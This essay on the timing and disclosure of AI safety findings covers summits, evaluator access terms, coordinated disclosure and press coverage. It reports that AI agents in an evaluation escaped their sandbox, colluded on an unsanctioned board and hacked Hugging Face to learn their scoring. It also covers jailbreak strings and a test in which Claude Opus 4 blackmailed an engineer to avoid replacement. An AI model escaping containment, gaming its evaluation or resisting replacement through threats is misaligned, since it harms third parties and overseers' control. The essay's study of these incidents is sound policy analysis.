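The session may have worked for reasons other than the evidence. It could have made mayors think about tax collection, but it had no effect on the use of another common policy, financial incentives for paying on time. A recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well, but a third of the uninvited municipalities already used reminders, so the idea was not new.

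The convention was well timed, since mayors heard the evidence just before they could use it. But every mayor in the trial was at the same point in the political calendar, so the trial cannot show whether the same session would have had less effect mid-term. Reminder letters are also cheap, easy and uncontroversial, unlike a law that restricts AI developers, which no single official can pass. The Brazilian result applies better to decisions that one official can make alone, such as adding a safety test to a government contract.

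### A report timed to summits

The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to time publication to summits whose dates are known in advance. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to commission it. Bengio's team published an interim version on 17 May 2024, four days before a summit opened in Seoul. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, 13 days before the summit in New Delhi.

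The team also published two shorter Key Updates in 2025, because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their risks, and the second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. An edition published in January can be badly out of date by the time a parliament debates a bill in November, so the updates also made the report more useful for decisions between summits.

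This schedule largely ensured that governments would notice the report. They had asked for it, and about 30 countries nominated representatives to a panel that commented on drafts, so officials could learn its contents before publication. But by design, the report makes no policy recommendations. In Kingdon's terms, it describes the problem and leaves the proposal and the political will to others.

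At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks, which were the report's subject. The report had come out only four days earlier, hardly enough time for so many governments to negotiate an agreement. Earlier drafts may have helped, or the governments may have been going to agree without the report. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. None of the summits for which Bengio's team timed the report adopted binding rules.

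The report reached each summit on time, but governments became less interested in discussing safety at summits. A scheduled meeting guarantees an audience, but it opens a policy window only if enough attending governments want to act.

### July to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, because it was sudden and unusual and harmed an identifiable victim. The next month, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

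| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers |
| August | METR publishes its investigation |
| September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 14 October | Eight US state attorneys general sue OpenAI |
| By mid-October | The Commission reportedly questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
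| 12 November | Nonprofits sue five AI developers |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on advanced AI |

California most clearly linked its response to the break-in. Its lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). The allegation does not show that the state acted because of METR's investigation, although a detailed account of what the agents did would help any lawyer preparing such a case.

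*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) described the European Commission's questions about how both companies contain and test their models. In December, Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open that month, after both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission could act because its new powers had begun on 2 August, a date the EU's AI Act had fixed long before the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the Commission may have less power than it needs.

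Other actions came after the break-in but have no documented link to it. The attorneys general followed a lawsuit that Florida had filed in June, before the attack. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they alleged ChatGPT had harmed its users, for example by encouraging delusions. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits relied on California's law against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings about AI.

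It is harder to tell what prompted the proposals in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, but the sponsors may have written the clause for other reasons. None of the proposals was law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

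Coxon's resignation complicates any explanation based on dates. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Researchers and public figures also issued a statement against Anthropic the day before its share sale in November. A legislator who acted in late November could have been responding to any of these, or several at once.

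The contrast between Brussels and Washington still fits Kingdon's account. The European Commission already had a law and could begin asking questions within about three months. The US Congress had no federal regulator for advanced AI and first had to debate whether to create one. Five months is too short to judge the outcome, since Birkland looked for the effects of disasters over two years.

### Being ready and being right

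Policymakers often decide faster than researchers can work. In *What makes an academic paper useful for health policy?* (2015), Whitty, who had just stepped down as chief scientific adviser at Britain's Department for International Development, writes that governments make many complex decisions in days or weeks, and a few months at most. He argues that a paper that is 80% right before a decision is worth ten that are 95% right afterwards, as long as it makes clear the limitations caused by working quickly. This rule is his own judgement and is not based on an experiment. British epidemiologists later quoted it in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021).

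Whether it holds depends on the cost of acting on a wrong result. If p is the chance that officials use a finding, q the chance that it is correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct finding and H the harm of acting on a wrong one, then:

expected value = p × (q × B − (1 − q) × H)

Suppose that officials have a 50% chance of using a quick study that is 80% likely to be correct, but only a 5% chance of using a slower one that is 95% likely to be correct. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct study and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. If H equals B, the quick study has an expected value of 0.30 B and the slow one 0.045 B. If H is four times B, the quick study has an expected value of zero and the slow one 0.0375 B. With these invented numbers, the slow study becomes the better choice once H exceeds about 3.6 times B.

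The case for releasing findings quickly is strongest when officials can easily reverse the decisions they base on them. If a safety test turns out to be faulty, a company can lift a temporary restriction on a model much more easily than a government can change a licensing system built around that test.

Whitty's condition that researchers state the limits of their work may also protect officials less than it seems. The Brazilian officials gave too little weight to sample size, even though the researchers told them how large each study was. If legislators read AI evaluations the same way, a hurried test of a few prompts could influence them almost as much as a thorough one.

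Researchers can do some of the work before a political decision comes up. Whitty considers a balanced synthesis of existing research the most useful thing academics can offer, and it has to exist already because there is no time to assemble one during a decision. Health researchers have designed rapid-response services for officials, since ordinary review programmes often cannot answer a specific question in time (*Designing a rapid response program to support evidence-informed decision-making in the Americas*). METR's investigation came out within about a month of the break-in, early enough for officials to use it in the autumn.

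Kingdon and Whitty disagree about how far researchers should go beyond evidence and prepare proposals. In Kingdon's account, successful advocates already have a solution prepared. Whitty advises most scientists to leave out policy recommendations, because they rarely understand the policy question well and working towards a recommendation can tempt them to play down inconvenient results. Officials also tend to discount papers that look like advocacy. Dividing the work would address both concerns. An evaluator could publish the test results and their limits, while a separate group drafts a clause that a legislator could put into a bill.

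## Who decides the publication date, and when findings are held back

An evaluator who has a result ready before a vote in parliament may not be free to publish it. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers usually attach conditions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the public rarely sees these terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Developers can also refuse a test, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

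METR could test the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without permission because anyone could download them, but it could start only once they were public. Evaluators often have to choose between getting early access to a model and controlling when they publish their findings.

### Before, at and after launch

In the weeks before launch, a developer can still postpone a model, retrain it or add safeguards without disrupting customers. Hardly anyone else can act, because few others know what the testers found. The testers also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists examples. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. METR began testing a version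 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings on 14 November. OpenAI launched the model five days later, which left little time to fix anything serious.

Developers usually publish a model's system card on launch day, along with benchmark scores, prices and demonstrations. By then the company has decided to deploy the model, but customers are still choosing whether to use it. Reporters have to get through a document that can exceed 100 pages while also writing about the product, so the launch draws attention away from the safety findings. The launch can also draw attention to them, because many reporters are writing about the model that day. One startling result may lead the coverage, as the blackmail experiment in the Claude Opus 4 system card did in 2025.

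After launch, outsiders can test the version people use, take as long as they need and choose their own publication date. The developer can still patch or restrict the model, but customers may by then depend on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. The developer may also have replaced the model before a careful study appears. This comparison is based on who can make which decisions at each stage, not on measurements of whether findings are acted on.

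Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card came out in mid-April, after people had been using the model for about three weeks, and several experts complained that it contained too little detail to judge the model's safety. If interest in Gemini faded as quickly as interest in the news stories that King and colleagues tracked, the card came out long after most of the launch coverage.

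### What the law now requires

California has since set a deadline for such documents in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer probably could not skip the report by calling a public launch experimental, because the law exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

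SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before launch. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

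The European Union puts more weight on telling the regulator. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report by the time they put one of the most capable models on the market. They may take up to 15 more business days if they act in good faith and send an interim report. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce a serious risk, so European officials can know of a danger that has not been made public.

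Both sets of rules prevent a long gap like Gemini's, but a company can meet them by publishing its safety report on launch day, when its own product news is getting the most attention. Neither requires companies to give the public time to read the report before the launch. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

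### What outside evaluators may publish

Until autumn 2026, evaluators with inside access often had to trust the company not to block their findings. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR's informal understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. It still warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

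Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under even stricter terms, because Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic did not veto it or redact anything. But even an unused veto can do damage, because evaluators may soften a result to avoid a dispute, and readers cannot tell whether they did.

The terms for outside evaluators changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access", and Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez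 Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two have described their own terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

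| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator may do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redact non-public information, but not veto the report | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| All four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request a delay | Publish independently, within an agreed scope |
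| Transluce's own terms | See the report first; forbid results on models used only inside OpenAI | State publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions; give the full version to a board committee |
| Apollo Research's own terms | Limit access to an agreed scope | Explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's right to request a delay fits its earlier position. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to allow time to fix problems before publishing.

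The restriction on internal models may affect publication dates more than any other term. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only about released models. If they find that an internal model deceives its users, the public may not hear about it until OpenAI releases that model, on a date OpenAI chooses. The committee that receives the full version oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's board, so someone with authority would know about the problem even while the public did not.

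In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot did not meet the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

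METR's first reports under the new Anthropic terms came out on 5 November and show how much a company can remove even without a veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR used its right to disclose this and listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions beyond the omissions noted in the report.

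The other report of 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement sixteen weeks after 15 July. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare, so a delay this long matters even when the immediate danger is small.

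### Research that companies keep to themselves

A company's researchers usually have no negotiated right to disclose that their employer has withheld findings. In April 2025, current and former Google DeepMind staff told the *Financial Times* that the company had tightened its review of papers and embargoed strategically important generative AI research for six months. One said the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. Staff also said it had blocked a paper about flaws in ChatGPT. A person close to the company disputed that it suppresses such work and said it routinely publishes security flaws after giving the affected company a chance to fix them.

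These accounts are anonymous and mostly concern commercial advantage, but the same review process could also distort the public record on safety. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests and three go badly. If it publishes all seven good results but only one bad one, readers see a failure rate of 12.5% (one in eight) instead of 30%. Even careful readers can't detect the problem, because every published result is accurate. Delaying the other two bad results by six months causes the same distortion until they are published, and six months can be the whole time that a model is the company's best.

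### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure to balance secrecy against publication. For example, a researcher might find that a chatbot's upload feature lets one user read another's files. She first reports the flaw privately to the developer, whose engineers reproduce it and start on a fix. The two sides agree on a publication date. On that day the developer releases the fix and an advisory, often with a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and look for the same mistake in their own products. If the developer does nothing, she publishes once a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, normally allows 90 days.

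The deadline matters because an attacker may find the flaw independently. If the chance of that is r in any month, the chance that it has happened within n months is:

P(attacker finds the flaw) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a hypothetical r of 10%, the chance is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. AI systems that search for flaws raise r for everyone, so keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) cited AI's growing abilities as a reason to adopt a formal policy for flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software. The resulting *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timetable. OpenAI may disclose a flaw publicly if the software's owner agrees, if attackers are already using the flaw or if the owner is unlikely to act, among other conditions. An open date gives owners time for difficult repairs but removes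 the pressure of a fixed deadline.

This procedure works when somebody is responsible for the flaw and can fix it, because the fix gives both sides a date to publish. Many AI safety findings have no responsible party and no fix. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that strings of odd characters could make several companies' chatbots answer harmful requests. They warned the companies before publishing. A company could block those particular strings, but the method could generate more, and no patch removed the underlying weakness, so waiting for a complete fix could have delayed publication for years.

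A finding about a whole class of models also has to go to many developers, so it is harder to keep secret. Some developers may have published their models' weights and be unable to change the copies already in use. Formal reporting systems suit narrower problems. For example, OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers (2025) covers technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is an important safety finding, but it isn't a flaw that an engineer could patch.

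### Four decisions about what to withhold

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of an AI developer holding back a model for safety reasons. In February the company described the text generator but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Critics complained that outsiders could not check the claim, and some called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing to train it.

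The nine months gave researchers time to study how people might misuse the model, but OpenAI could not stop others from building a similar one. Misuse may have been rare because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model was never very dangerous.

Withholding would have achieved little in the case of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found it in 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). This is an especially clear case of a finding being acted on. The proposal had identifiable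 owners, the authorities had not yet adopted it, and nobody had deployed it, so publishing the attack put no users at risk. Few AI safety findings meet all of these conditions.

PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, was in the opposite position. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in it and reported them to its maintainers. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, but word leaked early (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, 2026). Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before site owners could install the fixes. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but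 nobody had reported mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK, 2026).

The leak did not cause a disaster, perhaps because the fixes were ready or because large sites took precautions. But a plan that relies on secrecy has to allow for a leak. With widely used software, the risk also continues after the fix comes out, because every site owner has to install it.

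On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found flaws in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The affected cryptography is harder to fix than PHP and far more widely used than HAWK. The companies had told the US government first, and their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and left out their methods. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Organisations around the world can therefore fix the problem by switching to those standards, but they have to do so one by one. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

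Officials also responded without a public paper. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, The Record, 2026). If the findings prompted the American advice, officials acted on them before any press coverage. Private notice worked because the agencies had authority over the networks at risk and experts who could judge the mathematics.

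Because the public statement was vague, people could not tell which systems were affected, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The *Financial Times* reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance. The companies could have named the unaffected systems that people worry about most, but each system they ruled out would have helped an attacker narrow down where to look.

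### Weighing delay against prompt release

Delaying publication helps most when the details would let someone cause harm and the people who can fix the problem are using the time to fix it. Both were true of PHP, and both appear to be true of the cryptographic weaknesses. Researchers seldom have to release all the details at once. They can announce that a flaw exists and how serious it is, let a trusted body check the evidence, and keep the method private until a stated date. The joint statement followed much of this pattern but gave no date for publishing the methods.

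The argument for delay is weaker for research on whether people could lose control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this science is too young for anyone to rely on an expert's private judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the companies' tests. If the methods may be wrong, other researchers need to see the evidence to find the mistakes, and an auditor's assurance that the evidence is sound is not a substitute.

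Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report put the two arguments in conflict. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase in speed. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report and requested the full text. That counts as uptake by the definition used here, since a parliamentary committee formally took up the finding within about three weeks.

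Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads its British and Irish business, wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Keeping it secret may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Nobody without the full report can judge which of these aims explains a given redaction. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

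Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar division, with a redacted version for the public and the full report for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Officials could then examine the evidence without competitors seeing it. Cotra's objection would remain, because the researchers best able to find a mistake in the methods would still not see them.

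## Press releases, news coverage and the blackmail experiment

Most officials never read the paper or system card that contains a safety finding. They hear about it from a news story or a briefing, which has to shorten the finding and usually leaves out some of its limits. Researchers have measured these omissions in medical news. In AI, Anthropic's finding that models blackmailed a fictional executive in a test is one that can be traced from publication to response.

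### How a paper becomes a news story

A university press officer usually drafts the press release from the paper and its abstract, and the scientists approve the text. Many press offices then post it on EurekAlert!, a service for journalists run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Alex, Ji and Flad (2025) explain in *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* that reporters can often read the release and the paper there under embargo. They can prepare a story early but must hold it until the paper comes out. For example, UCSD embargoed its 1991 press release on the newspaper strike study until 6 p.m. on 16 October, the evening before the journal's issue date. Some organisations also hold a briefing during the embargo, where reporters can question the researchers.

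Reporters then seek comment from experts who were not involved in the research. In Britain, the Science Media Centre gathers such comments and sends them to newsrooms. In its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, from 29 September 2026, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that it was impossible to tell from the published information how likely this particular model was to cause harm. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that the flaws could pose serious risks, especially if the model could reach real people's data and accounts. A reporter with room for one quotation would write a different story depending on which expert they chose.

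A sub-editor normally writes the headline, which is usually written last. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) points out that this puts the sub-editor one step further from the press release than the reporter.

Caveats can drop out at any of these stages, but many are missing from the start. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues examined 70 press releases about medical trials in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), looking for "spin", meaning wording that plays up a treatment's benefits. Only ten mentioned the study's limits. The team also found news stories for 41 of the trials. The abstracts of 17 of these trials contained spin, and in 16 cases the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, three had press releases that added some,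 and the news repeated it. Judging spin is partly subjective, and the two assessors agreed only moderately, but the pattern is strong enough to suggest that most of the distortion began in the scientists' own abstracts.

Reporters seldom add the missing limitations. *Characteristics of Medical Research News Reported on Front Pages of Newspapers* looked at 417 front-page stories based on published studies. Only 24% correctly stated the type of study, and 2% challenged the findings.

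### How much a press release adds

Papers with a press release get far more news coverage than papers without one. Alex and colleagues checked 15 American news sources for coverage of 1,155 archaeology papers from seven journals. Of the 224 papers with a release on EurekAlert!, 158 (71%) got coverage from at least one source, compared with 209 of the 931 others (22%).

Part of this gap exists because press offices pick papers they expect reporters to like. Suppose a university publishes 100 interesting papers and 100 dull ones, and newspapers cover 60% of the interesting papers and 10% of the dull ones, whether or not there is a press release. The press office writes releases for 80 of the interesting papers and 20 of the dull ones. Newspapers then cover 50 of the 100 papers with a release and 20 of the 100 without one. The releases appear to raise coverage by 30 percentage points, although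 in this example they have no effect.

The archaeology data contain some of this selection. The odds of coverage were 2.4 for papers with a release (158 covered, 66 not) and 0.29 for the rest (209 covered, 722 not), a ratio of about 8.3. After the researchers allowed for the journal, the year, the region and whether the paper was about the Old Stone Age, the ratio fell to between 4.1 and 4.3. They had no measure of how interesting each finding was, so the real effect is probably smaller still. But some papers in the comparison group may have had releases elsewhere, which would hide part of the effect.

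The gap is wider in environmental health, where selection may be stronger because so few papers get a press release. Fuoco and colleagues studied 273 papers on how PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, affect human health. The 17 papers with a press release averaged 156 on an index of online attention, compared with 7.4 for the others. A few popular papers could account for much of the higher average, since the top score was 734 and the median was 2. The researchers found several papers without releases that they considered just as newsworthy, and these scored between 0 and 7, but they chose the examples themselves.

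Papers with prompt press releases also got more attention. Those with releases on the day of publication scored 235 on average, while those with releases more than a day later scored 37. This comparison covers just 16 papers, and press offices may prepare most carefully for the papers they expect to do well.

The PFAS papers with a release also collected citations about two thirds faster, though this too could reflect selection. The newspaper strike of 1978 is better evidence that coverage itself changes what specialists read. Articles that the *New York Times* covered were normally cited more for at least ten years, but Yavchitz and colleagues note that this advantage was absent during the strike. UCSD claimed in its press release that this "disproves" the selection theory, but gave no citation figures for the strike there. Because the strike provided only three months of articles, even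 an advantage caused by selection could have disappeared by chance, so the data make selection less likely but don't rule it out.

### Exaggeration and coverage

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested whether a bolder press release helps a paper more than a cautious one. They studied 462 health-related press releases from 20 British universities and 668 news stories about the same papers. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond anything in the paper. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher rates of cancer, the claim that wine causes cancer was exaggerated.

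| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Exaggerated news when the release was exaggerated / when it was not | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Releases that got coverage: exaggerated / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% / 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) | 59% / 52% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% / 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) | 57% / 50% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% / 10% | 56 (15 to 211) | 50% / 43% |

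Exaggerated releases were much more likely to lead to exaggerated news. They also got about seven percentage points more coverage in all three comparisons, but chance could easily explain differences of that size. The intervals ran from 6 points less coverage to 21 points more for advice, from 9 less to 22 more for causal claims, and from 13 less to 27 more for animal research. The study gives no good evidence that exaggeration increases coverage, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

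The follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), examined 534 press releases from leading journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*. Exaggeration in the release again went with exaggeration in the news, with odds ratios of 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) for advice and 10.9 (3.9 to 30.1) for causal claims. The results on coverage were less consistent. Releases with exaggerated advice were covered less often than those without it (34% against 53%), while releases with exaggerated causal claims were covered more often (66% against 49%). Only the difference for advice was statistically significant.

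The team also combined the two sets of releases to study caveats. When a release contained a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. Releases with such a caveat also got more coverage (63% against 47%). Releases with caveats about advice got less coverage (48% against 56%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. These figures do not show that caveats attract reporters, because press officers may have added caveats mainly to stories they already expected to do well.

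Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 press releases shortly before issuing them. For each release, the researchers randomly chose whether to suggest wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect, both, or neither. Releases in the last group received only a harmless suggestion, such as "drink" for "beverage". The researchers then analysed 2,257 news items without knowing which suggestions each release had received.

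The press offices could reject the suggestions, and many had already started to write more carefully. As a result, 76% of press release headlines matched the evidence in the groups with wording suggestions, compared with 70% in the other groups, which left little difference to detect.

| Outcome | With the suggestion | Without it | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% | 52% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
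| Main claim in the news matches the evidence | 62% | 60% | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| News states whether the study can establish cause | 15% | 10% | 0.9 to 2.6 |
| Release gets coverage, wording suggestion | 55% | 55% | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Release gets coverage, cause-and-effect statement | 53% | 56% | 0.8 to 1.03 |

The researchers also compared releases by their final content, but this comparison was not randomised. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, 20% of news items did too, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not. The randomised groups give a similar result. The suggestion raised the share of releases with a statement by 23 points (from 17% to 40%) and the share of news items with one by 5 points, and 5 divided by 23 is about 22%. This agreement is reassuring, but the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

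Careful wording therefore reduces news coverage little, if at all, as far as anyone has measured, though between half and four fifths of stories still omit a caveat that the release contains. These results come from British health research, and most of the exaggerations were subtle, such as "boosts" for "might increase". They do not show whether reporters would treat a plain account of an AI experiment differently from a dramatic account of the same experiment.

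### Blackmail in a system card

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, linked to the PDF because Anthropic did not seem to have made a web page for it.

In one set of tests, Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The emails it could read implied that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

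Anthropic gave three important caveats. The company in the test was fictional. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, and when it had other options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Finally, extreme actions of this kind were rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, although more common than in earlier models. The first two caveats appear alongside the 84% figure, but the third is four pages earlier, in a summary of the findings, so a reporter who turned straight to the section on blackmail would have missed it.

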